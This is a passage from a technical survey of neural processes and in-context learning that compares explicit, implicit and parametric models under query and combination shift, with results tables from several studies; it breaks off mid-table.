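Both models tend to underfit. Kim, Mnih and colleagues (2019) showed in *Attentive Neural Processes* that neural processes predict inaccurately even at the inputs in their context, whose correct outputs they have been given. They suggested that the average causes this because it gives every example the same weight, which makes it hard for the prediction function to recover the examples that matter for a particular query.

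The same weakness appears in the image experiments of Garnelo and colleagues, in which x is a pixel's position and y its colour. They gave a conditional neural process some pixels from a photograph of a face and measured its squared error over the whole picture. With 10 random pixels, the network's error was 0.039, lower than a Gaussian process's 0.247, because the network had learned what faces look like. With 1,000 pixels, the network's error was 0.009, higher than both the Gaussian process's 0.001 and the 0.007 from copying from the nearest known pixels.

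To address this, Kim and colleagues tried widening the bottleneck, testing widths from 128 to 1,024 on curves with one input and one output. Wider vectors helped up to a point, beyond which training became too slow. Lack of space cannot be the whole explanation, because their contexts had at most 100 points, or 200 numbers, and the widest vector had about five times as many entries. Training did not find an encoding that the prediction function could decode accurately.

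### When the latent is the whole context

For some tasks, though, the bottleneck really is too small. One is regression on data from a Gaussian process, for which a common kernel is k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/2ℓ²), where ℓ sets the distance over which the function changes appreciably. The kernel formula used earlier for lines then gives the mean prediction at a query x:

Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ), with α = (K + σ²I)⁻¹y

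where K holds the similarities among the context inputs and σ² is the noise variance. For lines, the query can move outside the sum, which leaves a single slope that serves for every query. The exponential kernel does not split in this way. Each example contributes a bump of its own, centred on its own input, and an exact prediction for arbitrary queries needs all the inputs and all the weights αᵢ.

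Mittal and colleagues therefore describe the latent in this task as either infinite-dimensional or equivalent to the stored context. An explicit model can copy a small context into its bottleneck but, unlike an implicit model, has to discard information once the context no longer fits.

An approximate answer may need much less. Two examples much closer together than ℓ carry nearly the same information about a smooth function. Statisticians therefore summarise a large dataset with M representative locations, called inducing points, which reduces the number of operations needed for inference from about n³ to M²n. *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* (2026) treats the width of a neural process's representation as analogous to M. The width needed for a given accuracy should then depend on how much the function varies over the region of interest, and only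 indirectly on n. Consistent with this, *Inference from Real-World Sparse Measurements* (2022) reports that models with a bottleneck could retrieve information from the context when the function varied little in space, but that functions with more variation required models without one.

### What replaced the early designs

The attentive neural process of Kim and colleagues replaces the common average r with a weighted average r*(x), whose weights depend on the query. Equal weights would recover the original model. It reproduced its context far more accurately than the original and reached a lower error in a tenth of the training time that the widest original model needed. But the query now has access to the individual examples, so this part of the model is implicit. A variant with a single attention operation used the nearest-neighbour shortcut, matching the context well but interpolating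 poorly between points. Using several attention heads in parallel gave smoother predictions.

Kim and colleagues kept the random latent z alongside the attention, and in one experiment the model stopped using z. When all the training curves came from a Gaussian process with the same kernel settings, the KL term quickly fell to zero, meaning that the encoder gave the same distribution for z with or without the targets. Attention was enough for good predictions, and using z would only have added to the KL penalty. A component labelled as a model's latent can therefore contain almost nothing about the task. When the kernel settings varied from curve to curve, the KL term stayed above zero and z represented some of the remaining uncertainty. Garnelo and colleagues had avoided the problem by removing the deterministic path, so that all information about the context had to pass through z.

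Nguyen and Grover (2022), in *Transformer Neural Processes*, dropped the random latent and the lower bound. They trained a transformer directly on the likelihood of the targets, with each answer conditioned on earlier ones. It outperformed all previous neural processes on regression, image completion and two kinds of sequential decision problem. The survey *The Neural Process Family* (2022) notes that attentive models still underfit somewhat, though less than the original models. The transformer has no single vector that represents the task, and Mittal and colleagues class it as implicit.

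Autoregressive prediction can produce coherent samples without a random latent. *Convolutional Conditional Neural Processes* (2024) applies it to an already trained model. The model predicts the answer to one query, samples a value from that prediction, and adds it to the context as if it were a real observation before going on to the next query. In the regression example, the expected answers at x = 3 and x = 6 are 4 and 8. If the sampled answer at x = 3 is 6, adding it to the context raises the slope estimate to 26/15 and the expected answer at x = 6 to 10.4, which keeps the second answer consistent with the first.

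The procedure needs a new prediction for every sampled value, and in a trained network the result can depend on the order of the queries. *Incremental Transformer Neural Processes* (2026) describes the underlying problem as a lack of conditional consistency, meaning that predicting several answers together need not give the same distribution as predicting them one at a time. In *On the Conditioning Consistency Gap in Conditional Neural Processes*, Young (2026) proved that one measure of the inconsistency, the change in a prediction when one example joins the context, shrinks as 1/n², where n is the number of examples in the context. It is typically about 0.0001 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) with 100 examples but can be substantial with fewer than ten. As Young acknowledges, this measure also includes legitimate learning. Exact Bayesian predictions for a line settle at the same rate, so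 the result is better evidence that predictions become stable than that they become consistent.

Some designs keep a bottleneck but let some information bypass it. *Efficient Autoregressive Inference for Transformer Probabilistic Models* (2025) includes a model that compresses the context into a fixed-size array of vectors and stores recently sampled answers in a separate buffer. The buffer slightly improved predictions, probably because new answers could bypass the compressed context.

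### The cost of many queries on one context

A bottleneck saves the most computation when many queries share a context, because the encoder runs only once. The table shows how computation grows with the number of examples, n, and queries, m. It leaves out constants such as network width, so the numbers in the last column indicate scale, not running time.

| Design | Growth in work | n = 100, m = 10,000 |
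|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, exact | n³ + n²m | 101 million |
| Conditional neural process | n + m | 10,100 |
| Explicit model with a transformer encoder | n² + m | 20,000 |
| Attentive neural process, or implicit transformer that processes the context once | n² + nm | 1.01 million |
| Implicit transformer that reprocesses the context for each query | (n + 1)²m | 102 million |

The last two rows differ in whether the examples can attend to the query. If they can, as in the implicit model that Mittal and colleagues tested in 2024, the representation of the context depends on the query, so the model must recompute it for each new query. If only the query attends to the examples, the model can reuse that representation, but it must still compare each new query with all n examples. With a single query, an explicit transformer has almost no advantage over either version.

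The conditional neural process also needs little computation to add a new example. It updates the average to r + (h(x, y) − r)/(n + 1) and can then discard the example. An exact Gaussian process and an implicit transformer both have to keep the examples or some representation of each one.

### Learning against a moving target

Training an explicit model's encoder and prediction function together is harder than training either alone. Suppose the encoder outputs a·z, where z is the true slope, and the prediction function multiplies this by b·x. The prediction is right whenever ab = 1, so many pairs of a and b work. If both are 0.5, either the encoder could correct the error by raising a to 2, or the prediction function could correct it by raising b to 2. If both change at once, ab becomes 4, and the predictions go from four times too small to four times too large. Small steps prevent this in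 the simple example, but in a large network the meaning of every number in the latent can shift during training, and the encoder and prediction function have to keep adjusting to each other. A parametric model avoids the problem by fixing b at 1.

Joint training does not always fail. The explicit models in the 2024 experiments of Mittal and colleagues nearly matched the implicit ones on tasks like those in training, but many of these tasks had just one or two input variables. Harder tasks appear in *Iterative Amortized Inference*, where Mittal and colleagues compared all three designs and also tried to overcome the limit on context length. A transformer in their experiments could process at most 100 examples at a time, so they let it refine its result over a series of small batches:

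θ₀ → θ₁ = h(θ₀, B₁) → θ₂ = h(θ₁, B₂) → … → θ_k

θ is the latent in the explicit model and the weights of a linear predictor in the parametric model. The implicit model has no state for the task, so it refines its answer to each query using the previous answer and a new batch. Training rewards each step only for its immediate improvement, not for its effect on later steps. With K batches of B examples, computation grows as KB², compared with (KB)² for processing everything at once, so ten batches of 100 take a tenth of the computation of a single context of 1,000. The explicit and parametric models can complete these steps once and then answer any number of queries, whereas the implicit model must repeat them all for each query.

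The explicit and parametric models can also receive the gradient of each batch's loss with respect to θ, which shows how a small change to θ would change the loss. The encoder uses this gradient as another input to a learned update, unlike methods that search for a better latent by gradient descent at test time. The implicit model has no θ, so it cannot use this gradient.

The settings were otherwise closely matched. All three designs used a transformer with eight layers and a width of 512, and trained on batches of 1 to 100 examples. The explicit model had an additional network as its prediction function, so a smaller main network cannot explain its results. In linear regression, each task had 100 random coefficients. In the image tasks based on MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing), each task scrambled the pixels with a new random projection and reassigned the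 labels, so the model had to work out the classes from the examples. The ImageNet tasks used 100 classes of photographs, already converted into features by a pretrained vision network. The results after ten steps were:

| Test | Parametric, examples only | Parametric, with gradients | Explicit, examples only | Explicit, with gradients | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, squared error | 0.3 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 4.7 |
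| MNIST, classification error | 36.6% | 32.0% | 88.8% | 75.1% | 9.7% |
| FashionMNIST, classification error | 29.8% | 30.5% | 90.1% | 45.1% | 17.8% |
| Trained on MNIST, tested on FashionMNIST | 35.3% | 32.0% | 90.0% | 69.5% | 24.2% |
| ImageNet, classification error | 93.2% | 92.5% | chance | chance | 12.3% |

The "with gradients" columns show results for models that received both the examples and the gradients. More steps usually improved results. For instance, the implicit model's regression error fell from 14.8 after one step to 4.7 after ten.

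Linear regression suits an explicit model, because 100 coefficients describe the task completely. All three designs learned most of the task, since always predicting zero would give an error of about 100. The explicit model's error was about half the implicit model's, and the parametric model's was several times lower than the explicit model's. Mittal and colleagues found this surprising, since an explicit model could in principle learn the same linear formula. They attribute the difference to the difficulty of training the two parts together.

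On the MNIST tasks, the explicit and implicit models rank in the opposite order. The explicit model given only examples did about as well as random guessing among ten labels. Even with gradients, its lowest error was 67.1%, after five steps, and five more steps increased it. Bottleneck size cannot fully explain the poor results, because adding gradients halved the error on FashionMNIST, from 90.1% to 45.1%. Mittal and colleagues suggest that gradients give the encoder a clearer signal while the prediction function is changing. The parametric results support this, since examples alone were enough when the prediction function was fixed.

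Joint training cannot explain why the parametric model also failed on ImageNet, where its error was at least 83% in every version. The version that used gradients alone, trained on the same ImageNet tasks, had an error of 14.7% on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, compared with 15.9% for the implicit model. This suggests that the number of classes was the main obstacle. A linear classifier for 100 classes has ten times as many weights as one for ten classes, and the encoder has to infer all of them from the examples. The implicit model can compare a new photograph with the labelled ones, and the pretrained features probably make that comparison easy by placing similar photographs close together.

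## Why the right latent may not help on unusual inputs

An explicit model can infer a good latent and still answer badly when the query lies outside the training range. The main evidence comes from a 2024 comparison by Mittal and colleagues (final version at the International Conference on Machine Learning, 2025), which tested whether preventing a model from comparing the query directly with the examples improves predictions on unusual queries.

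### The design of the comparison

The implicit model was a standard eight-layer transformer. Each example was one token, a final token held the query with a placeholder for its answer, and all tokens could attend to one another. The explicit model's encoder was a four-layer transformer that produced a latent of 256 numbers. The prediction function was either another four-layer transformer or a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with three hidden layers of 512 units and no attention.

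Mittal and colleagues controlled for the number of parameters and trained every model from scratch, with 16 to 128 examples per context. The tasks were:

| Task | What the model predicts | Task latent |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | a number, from one input | the slope |
| Nonlinear regression | a number, from two inputs | the weights of a random network with 64 hidden units |
| Sinusoid regression | the sum of three waves with fixed frequencies | the three amplitudes |
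| Gaussian process regression | the value of a random smooth function | no finite list of numbers |
| Neuron simulation | a neuron's voltage at a given time | the densities of two ion channels |
| Linear and nonlinear classification | one of two classes, from two inputs | the coefficients or network weights that set the boundary |
| Raven's matrices | the missing cell of a 3×3 puzzle grid | the rule by which the cells change |
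| Alchemy | what a potion does to a stone | a graph of transformations and two maps |
| Gene targeting | the hidden half of a cell's gene activity | the one or two genes that experimenters targeted |

The synthetic regression and classification tasks tested query shift, in which only the queries changed and their standard deviation was three times its training value. The three reasoning tasks (the last three rows) tested combination shift. Alchemy, for example, has 109 graphs, 48 potion maps and 32 stone maps, which make 167,424 possible environments. Mittal and colleagues held back 100,000 of these for testing and trained on the rest.

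Query shift cannot change the latent in an explicit model, because the encoder never receives the query and the contexts look just like those in training, so any additional error must arise after the bottleneck. Either the prediction function is wrong for large queries, or large queries magnify small errors in the latent. For instance, an error of 0.1 in a slope changes the prediction by 0.1 at x = 1 and by 0.9 at x = 9.

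### Results by task group

On queries and tasks like those in training, all the models predicted accurately, and the implicit model was usually slightly ahead. Under the shifts, the results depended on the type of task:

| Task group | Shift | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | query | all models much worse than in training; the implicit model degraded slightly less |
| Classification | query | all models fairly accurate, with similar scores |
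| Reasoning | combination | all models fairly accurate, with similar scores |

The rise in regression error does not by itself prove that a model has failed, because even exact inference becomes less certain as the query gets larger, as in the two-example regression from earlier. In Gaussian process regression, the function's value at a query far from every example is almost unrelated to the examples, so the best prediction is close to the average over all functions. Judging the models requires comparing their error with the best achievable error on the same queries.

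Classification is easier than regression on distant queries because the model only has to put the query on the correct side of the boundary between the classes. A query three times as far from the origin is usually also further from that boundary, so the model can get the size of z·x badly wrong and still get the sign right. All the models did well on classification and reasoning, which left little room for a bottleneck to improve the results. There was more room for improvement on regression, but the bottleneck didn't help.

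### Testing the two parts separately

Mittal and colleagues first tested whether poor latents from the encoder were the problem. They added a linear readout that predicted the true latent from the bottleneck, and trained the encoder to reduce the readout's error as well as the prediction error. If poor latents were the problem, this extra loss should have improved the predictions, but it brought only minor gains on Raven's matrices and none on the other tasks. In most tasks, a linear readout could already recover the true latent from the ordinary explicit model's bottleneck.

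Mittal and colleagues then replaced the explicit model's learned prediction function with the true one. In linear regression, a learned linear map converted the bottleneck into a slope, which the model multiplied by the query. The resulting parametric model did substantially better on the shifted tests and effectively solved most of the tasks. They concluded that the explicit model learns to infer the right latent but not how to use it.

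Replacing the prediction function with the true formula may also improve the latents, because a fixed formula makes the encoder easier to train. The successful linear readouts make better latents a less likely explanation, but high average readout accuracy can hide small errors that matter for large queries. A cleaner test would freeze the encoder from an ordinary explicit model, read out the slope and apply the true formula to it.

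Nonlinear regression was the exception. The model with the true prediction function performed poorly, and Mittal and colleagues suggest that the latent was too difficult to infer. A network with two inputs and 64 hidden units has at least 2 × 64 + 64 = 192 weights, while a context contained 72 examples on average, each with a single label. Many sets of weights also produce the same function. The output stays the same if two hidden units are swapped together with their weights, or if everything that feeds into a unit is doubled and its outgoing weight is halved. Inferring one particular set of weights is therefore harder than just predicting the next label. A model that compares directly with the examples doesn't have to infer the weights.

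### A function that is right only in the training range

The linear regression task shows how a prediction function can go wrong with a perfect latent. Suppose the encoder supplies the exact slope z, and both z and x came from N(0, 1) in training. The prediction function has to multiply them. A common type of MLP consists of ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network cannot multiply two inputs exactly, so it has to approximate the product with flat pieces. One way to do this uses the identity

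zx = [(z + x)² − (z − x)²] / 4

which reduces multiplication to squaring. *Neural Network Approximation* (2026) uses it to construct a ReLU network that multiplies two numbers between −1 and 1. Adding four units to each layer of this network cuts the bound on its error to a quarter. But the bound holds only for inputs in that range.

A cruder network with 16 hidden units is enough to show what happens outside the range. Replace each square u² with a function s(u) that equals u² at the whole numbers from −4 to 4, follows straight lines between them, and continues along its last line beyond 4 in either direction. The network outputs [s(z + x) − s(z − x)]/4. When z + x and z − x both lie between −4 and 4, as they do for about 99% of training pairs, its error is at most 1/16. For a slope of 4/3, the outputs are:

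| Query x | True value of z·x | Network's output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 3.83 |
| 5 | 6.67 | 4.67 |
| 9 | 12.00 | 4.67 |
| 90 | 120.00 | 4.67 |

The output stops growing because both squares have reached their last straight segments. These segments have the same slope, so increasing x further adds the same amount to each square and cancels in the subtraction. The output is then 3.5z, whatever the query. When the queries have three times the training standard deviation, about 30% of pairs fall outside the accurate range.

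Gradient descent may not find this particular network. But the training loss only measures predictions for pairs like those in training, where the network almost matches true multiplication, so the loss barely favours either one.

*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) gives a more general reason to expect such failures. It proves that, outside the training range, the output of a two-layer ReLU MLP trained by gradient descent quickly becomes linear along any straight path away from the origin. The product of z and x isn't linear when both grow together. If both double, from (4/3, 9) to (8/3, 18), the true answer quadruples from 12 to 48, but the small network's output only doubles, from 4.67 to 9.33.

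For any single slope, the target is linear in x, and MLPs extrapolate linear functions well, according to the experiments in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*. But an explicit model has a harder task, because it must use one prediction function for every slope.

The theorem does not cover all the networks in the comparison, since one version of the prediction function was a transformer. It also does not automatically extend to smooth alternatives to ReLU. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports that a network of GELU units, a popular alternative of this kind, diverged in both directions, although the shape of a single unit suggests that the network would level off on one side. Different architectures can therefore fail in different ways, though in the experiments of Mittal and colleagues, the MLP and transformer versions both did badly on shifted regression queries.

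### What the true formula adds

The true prediction function also has an advantage over a learned one in this test, because its formula contains information that the training data lack. In the sinusoid task, training queries cover only a limited stretch of the waves. The formula specifies that the waves continue with the same frequencies, but a learned function could match them within that stretch and do anything outside it. The better results with the formula show that the latent is usable, but not that a better training method would have found the formula from the same data.

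The practical advantage of the explicit design may be that someone who knows the physics or the form of the regression can replace the model's prediction function. A standard transformer has no separate part to replace. *Explicit Knowledge Factorization Meets In-Context Learning* (Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2024), a workshop paper by the same team, reported that models with separate parts can more easily incorporate domain knowledge, and that this significantly improves their performance.

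That advantage is narrower than the original hypothesis that the bottleneck would improve generalisation by itself. It also requires knowing the right formula. Supplying the formula may not help if its parameters are as hard to infer as the weights in nonlinear regression.

### More inputs, longer contexts and larger models

The main linear regression task had only one input, so the explicit model might have shown its strengths on a harder version. Mittal and colleagues therefore ran a further set of linear regressions, starting from a base configuration with 100 inputs, 75 to 125 examples and an eight-layer model. They varied one property at a time:

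- 50, 100 or 250 inputs
- contexts of about 50, 100 or 250 examples
- three model sizes, with 4, 8 or 16 layers and a matching increase in width

The explicit model again split its layers equally between the encoder and the prediction function. On shifted queries, both models responded to these changes in similar ways, but the implicit model reliably did better. The explicit model outperformed it only when it had the true prediction function.

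Some error in these experiments was unavoidable. With 250 inputs and 100 noiseless examples, the context determines the weights in only 100 of 250 directions, so even exact inference leaves 60% of the error of a model that always answers zero. But this limit also applied to the model with the true formula, so it cannot explain that model's lead. The size of the bottleneck is also unlikely to explain it, since the bottleneck held 256 numbers in the base configuration and even the largest regression had only 250 weights.

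These runs weaken the objection that the result arose only because the tasks were very small. But they cover only linear regression, and even the largest model was tiny compared with language models.

### Implicit models have boundaries too

The implicit model's small lead in regression does not mean it learned to extrapolate. Other experiments with small transformers show similar failures without any bottleneck. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) trained a transformer on linear functions with inputs between 0 and 1 and tested it on inputs between −1 and 0. Its predictions were accurate in the first interval but much worse in the second, even though the inputs there were no larger in magnitude.

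Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024), in *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*, found "boundary values" in all of their small transformers that limited how far the models could generalise. Training on a wider range moved the boundaries outwards but made the models less precise. The 16-unit multiplication network has the same trade-off. If its straight pieces are three times as long, it covers the range from −12 to 12, but its largest error within the range it covers rises from 1/16 to 9/16. More units would restore the precision, so the trade-off in this network comes from limited capacity, which may partly explain the trade-off in transformers too.

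Some shifts do only limited harm. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) trained a transformer on linear functions with 20 inputs and allowed the query to come from a different distribution than the examples. The transformer's error rose only gradually under several changes to the prompt and stayed close to that of least squares. The kind of shift and the details of training evidently matter, so the failures that Mittal and colleagues found in regression do not hold for all transformers.

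### Evidence from other kinds of model

Mittal and colleagues deliberately used the simplest possible bottleneck and left better explicit architectures to later work. They attribute the failures to fundamental limitations of the transformer architecture, but their experiments support the more modest conclusion that ordinary MLPs and transformers trained on a narrow range of queries did not learn a prediction function that works outside that range.

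In *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) provide independent evidence that the prediction function can fail even when the latent is correct. They removed the encoder and gave an image-generating network the exact coordinates at which to draw a blurred spot, with separate inputs for the horizontal and vertical coordinates. Training covered every value of each coordinate but included no spots in one region of the image. When they asked for a spot there, the network drew several, in effect superimposing training images. This is combination shift, not query shift, but the latent was correct by construction, so errors in it cannot explain the failure.

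Liang and colleagues fixed the problem in two ways. First, they gave each coordinate its own set of two-dimensional patterns and penalised complicated ones. Second, they kept a standard network and added training images of single vertical and horizontal stripes, which showed the effect of each coordinate separately. The number of training images needed for 90% accuracy grew roughly as the cube of the image's width with spots alone, but only in proportion to the width when stripes were added. The second result suggests that choosing suitable training data can sometimes correct the prediction function without a new architecture or a known formula.

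Mittal and colleagues' linear regression results in *Iterative Amortized Inference* suggest that a learned prediction function can hurt performance even within the training range.

*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) reports a looser parallel in pretrained language models. Unrelated words were arranged on a hidden grid or line, and four open models, with 4 to 27 billion parameters, read long sequences that revealed which words were neighbours. The models' hidden states came to reflect the layout. The models then had to infer a rule, such as "move two steps down", from up to ten examples in the prompt and apply it to another word. On a 4×4 grid, accuracy on the one-step and two-step rules was only about 40%. When the prompt stated each word's coordinates, some models exceeded 75%.

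Lepori and colleagues call such representations inert, meaning that a researcher can read them from the model but the model doesn't use them for the task. The match with the explicit model is imperfect, because the hidden states reflected the layout less faithfully in the examples of the rule than in the original sequence. The models may therefore have lacked some of the information where they needed it, whereas in an explicit model the whole latent always reaches the prediction function. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which newer models have since replaced, write out their reasoning before answering. They did better on lines, but their accuracy collapsed on grids.

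Other work on language models gives the encoder a larger role. *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Han et al., 2025) found that the quality of a model's internal task encoding predicts how well it performs in context. Further training of the earlier layers could improve both more than training the later ones. These findings need not contradict the comparison of explicit and implicit models, where query shift left the quality of the latent unchanged by design. A language model given an unfamiliar task may fail before it infers the task.

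Separating inference from prediction can also help when the task is ambiguous, which is a separate problem from extrapolation. Gagnon, Elmoznino and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Token Prediction Should be Ambiguity-Sensitive*, trained transformers on sequences from about 12,000 related hidden Markov models. The transformers' predictions were furthest from the exact Bayesian ones near the start of a sequence, when many tasks were still plausible. The researchers then built a two-part predictor. One network used the sequence so far to sample possible task latents, a transformer made a prediction for each sample, and the final prediction was the average.

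With a 1.1-million-parameter transformer and five samples, this predictor came about as close to the exact answer as an ordinary transformer with 6.3 million parameters. This comparison overstates the saving in parameters because it leaves out the sampling network, which Gagnon and colleagues made larger than necessary. The benefit shrank as the transformers grew. At the largest size, the ordinary transformer was more accurate than the two-part predictor, no matter how many samples the predictor used.

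## New combinations of known task parts

Under combination shift, a task combines parts that all occurred in training, but never together. The ability to handle such tasks is called compositional or systematic generalisation. It matters because training can cover only a small share of the combinations in a rich family of tasks. Six parts taken two at a time give 15 combinations, and 16 parts taken three at a time give 560.

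To handle an unseen combination of known task parts, a model has to treat the parts as independently variable. The training data don't require this, and exact inference under the training prior rules out unseen combinations. The best-known evidence that a separate latent helps comes from a small experiment in which the experimenters built every task.

### Tasks built from six modules

Kobayashi, Schug and colleagues (2024), in *When can transformers compositionally generalize in-context?*, generated regression tasks from six modules, θ₁ to θ₆. Each module is a 16 × 16 matrix of random weights that stays the same in every task. The task latent z holds six numbers, which set how much of each module goes into the first layer of a small network that labels the inputs:

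W(z) = z₁θ₁ + … + z₆θ₆, y = aᵀσ(W(z)x)

Here x is a list of 16 numbers, σ is the GELU function, and a is a fixed vector that turns 16 hidden values into one answer. Kobayashi and colleagues also rescaled W(z) to keep the outputs in a reasonable range. Each task used two modules, with weights between 0.5 and 1 that sum to 1.5, so z might be (0.6, 0.9, 0, 0, 0, 0). Training covered 12 of the 15 possible pairs, and the test tasks came from the other three: 1 and 4, 2 and 5, and 3 and 6.

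The implicit model was a standard transformer that received the examples and the query together and output the answer. The explicit model worked in three steps:

1. A transformer processes the examples and outputs a code of six numbers.
2. A hypernetwork multiplies six learned matrices by these numbers and adds them up.
3. The sum becomes the first layer of a network with one hidden layer, which receives only the query and outputs the answer.

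Both models trained only on the squared error of their answers, without access to z or the true modules.

The hypernetwork transformer succeeded on the held-out pairs, but the standard transformer failed. To test whether the standard transformer had misidentified the task, Kobayashi and colleagues fitted a linear readout of z on the training pairs and applied it to the held-out ones. The readout recovered z from both models. The standard transformer therefore contained the necessary information about the new task but still gave wrong answers, much like the explicit models of Mittal and colleagues under query shift.

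Kobayashi and colleagues chose the size and training settings of both models by their average score on the held-out pairs. This probably inflates the hypernetwork transformer's score a little, but it makes the standard transformer's failure more convincing, because that model had the same advantage.

The hypernetwork transformer's success did not extend to tasks unrelated to the six modules. In a control experiment, the labels came from a network of the same shape with newly drawn random weights. The hypernetwork transformer failed completely on these tasks, while the standard transformer kept a modest ability to solve them. A 16 × 16 matrix can vary in 256 directions, and the six modules span only six of them, so on average they capture about 2% of a random matrix (measured by its squared size). A decoder that can express only sums of the modules therefore has almost no way to represent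 such a task.

### Connected and disconnected support

A second control changed which pairs of modules appeared in training, while keeping their number at six:

| Training set | Pairs of modules |
|---|---|
| Connected | 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 4–5, 5–6, 6–1 |
| Disconnected | 1–2, 2–3, 1–3, 4–5, 5–6, 4–6 |

Every module appears twice in each set, but no task in the disconnected set combines one of the first three modules with one of the last three. The hypernetwork transformer generalised much worse after training on the disconnected set. The standard transformer's score on new pairs hardly changed, which suggests that it never relied on the modular structure.

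Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023) provide the theory behind this control in *Discovering Modular Solutions that Generalize Compositionally*. They distinguish two requirements on the training tasks. Compositional support means that every module occurs in at least one training task. Connected support means that any two modules are linked by a chain of training tasks in which each task shares a module with the next.

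A small example shows why the first requirement isn't enough. Suppose two modules each supply the weights (1, −1) to a network with one input and two ReLU units, whose outputs are added. Either module alone produces ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|. Together, their weights add up to (2, −2), and the output is 2|x|. Suppose a learner has stored the second module with its units in the opposite order, as (−1, 1). Each module alone still produces |x|, so tasks that use only one of them can't reveal the mistake. But the combined weights are now (0, 0), so the output is 0 for every x. One training task that uses both modules would rule this out. In the disconnected set, the same ambiguity exists between modules 1–3 and modules 4–6.

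Schug and colleagues proved that, with connected support, a hypernetwork that fits a small number of tasks perfectly will almost surely handle every combination of modules, provided it has the same dimensions as the hypernetwork that generated the data. For pairs of modules, the number is three tasks per pair, so six modules linked in a chain of five pairs would need 15 tasks. The learned modules are then a linear mixture of the true ones, so a linear readout can recover the true latent from the learned one. The theorem assumes unlimited examples of each task and doesn't guarantee that training will reach a perfect fit.

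Schug and colleagues found the latent for each task by gradient descent, whereas Kobayashi and colleagues later used a transformer. Schug and colleagues' hypernetworks generalised to new combinations, but MAML and ANIL, two common methods without modules, did not. The hypernetworks generalised less well when they were much larger than the network that produced the data, and they lost accuracy when a test task combined more modules than any training task had.

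### What a standard transformer could have computed

The standard transformer's failure does not come from a limit on what transformers can express. Kobayashi and colleagues give an explicit construction for a transformer with linear attention. It starts with one token holding the query x and another holding z, and needs a single layer:

1. The layer has one attention head per module. Head m turns the query token into the vector θₘx.
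2. The attention score between the two tokens in head m is zₘ, so the head contributes zₘθₘx.
3. The heads' contributions add up to W(z)x in the token that holds z.
4. The layer's ordinary feed-forward part applies σ and the fixed vector a, which gives y.

Earlier layers would have to infer z first, and the successful readout suggests that they could. The construction doesn't carry over exactly to the networks in the experiment, which used the exponential form of attention and had at most four heads per layer. The construction needs six heads for six modules. But a network with several layers could divide the computation among them, so this is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

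*Attention as a Hypernetwork* (Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2025), by members of the same team, points out that ordinary multi-head attention already has the form of a hypernetwork. For any two tokens, the heads' attention weights act as a short code that determines how to mix the heads' matrices, just as z mixes the modules. Every transformer therefore has the components needed for the solution, but in the six-module experiment, gradient descent found a different one that fitted the training pairs well enough.

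### The bottleneck or the decoder?

Kobayashi and colleagues attribute the hypernetwork transformer's success to its separation of task inference from task execution. Mittal and colleagues imposed the same separation and found no benefit, including on reasoning tasks that tested unseen combinations. The results are compatible because the hypernetwork transformer differs from the standard one in having both a bottleneck and a decoder with the same form as the process that generated the data. Mittal and colleagues' explicit models had only the bottleneck, followed by a general-purpose MLP or transformer.

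The form of the decoder limits what the model can learn about each module. In the hypernetwork, the first-layer weights are a linear function of the code, so the model must use the same matrix for module 1 in the pair 1–4 as it learned from the pair 1–2. An MLP that receives the code and the query can treat module 1 differently in every pair, and the training loss doesn't penalise this as long as the outputs for the training pairs are correct. The hypernetwork also multiplies the code by the query exactly, which an MLP can only approximate.

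Feeding the same six-number code to an ordinary MLP would directly test how much the bottleneck contributes by itself, but Kobayashi and colleagues do not report this test. The results of Mittal and colleagues suggest that the bottleneck alone would contribute little. The hypernetwork transformer is in effect between an explicit model and a parametric one, because its designers supplied the form of the answer and training only had to find the modules.

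If this explanation is right, a hypernetwork should do poorly when tasks combine other than by adding weights. Fehr and Torr (2026) tested such a case in *On-the-fly Weight Generation*, using ARC-1D, a set of puzzles in which three input–output pairs demonstrate a transformation of a row of coloured cells, such as mirroring it or filling a gap. Their hypernetwork generated all the weights of a small transformer from the three pairs, and the transformer then had to transform a new row without access to the pairs. They trained the hypernetwork on 14 single transformations and tested it on 10 two-step combinations, such as mirroring followed by filling.

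The generated networks got 57.4% of new puzzles exactly right on the training transformations, but only 1.0% on the combinations. Telling the hypernetwork which transformation each training puzzle used raised accuracy on the training transformations to 93.0% and lowered it on the combinations to 0.05%. Without this label, about three quarters of individual cells were still correct on the combinations, but unchanged cells can account for some of that.

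This model had both the bottleneck and the hypernetwork but still did not generalise to new combinations. Its decoder did not match the tasks, because applying one transformation after another is not the same as adding the weights of two networks. The training set also contained no combinations. Schug and colleagues had found that hypernetworks fail in that situation even when the decoder does match, because tasks with one module each can never connect the modules. Fehr and Torr's result cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

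Another way to build in the structure is to store the modules separately and learn how they tend to follow one another. *Compositional meta-learning through probabilistic task inference* (2025) describes a model that does this. It solves a new task without changing its weights, by inferring which modules to combine, somewhat as a program search looks for a sequence of operations. In two abstract domains, the model recovered the true modules and the statistics of their combinations.

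### Larger networks and more varied tasks

The strongest evidence that none of this structure is necessary comes from *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (2025) by Redhardt, Akram and Schug, three members of Kobayashi's team. They trained ordinary MLPs on nearly the same kind of task, again built from weighted sums of modules. Each network received the query and a description of the task as a single input. The description could be z itself, a sentence naming the modules, a scrambled version of z, or a set of examples. When it is a set of examples, the MLP is an implicit model with no bottleneck.

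The table shows results for 16 modules, with up to three per task. All figures are R² scores, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. The middle columns show how well a linear readout recovered z from the description and from the network's third layer.

| Task description | z read from description | z read from third layer | Accuracy on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
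| z itself | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
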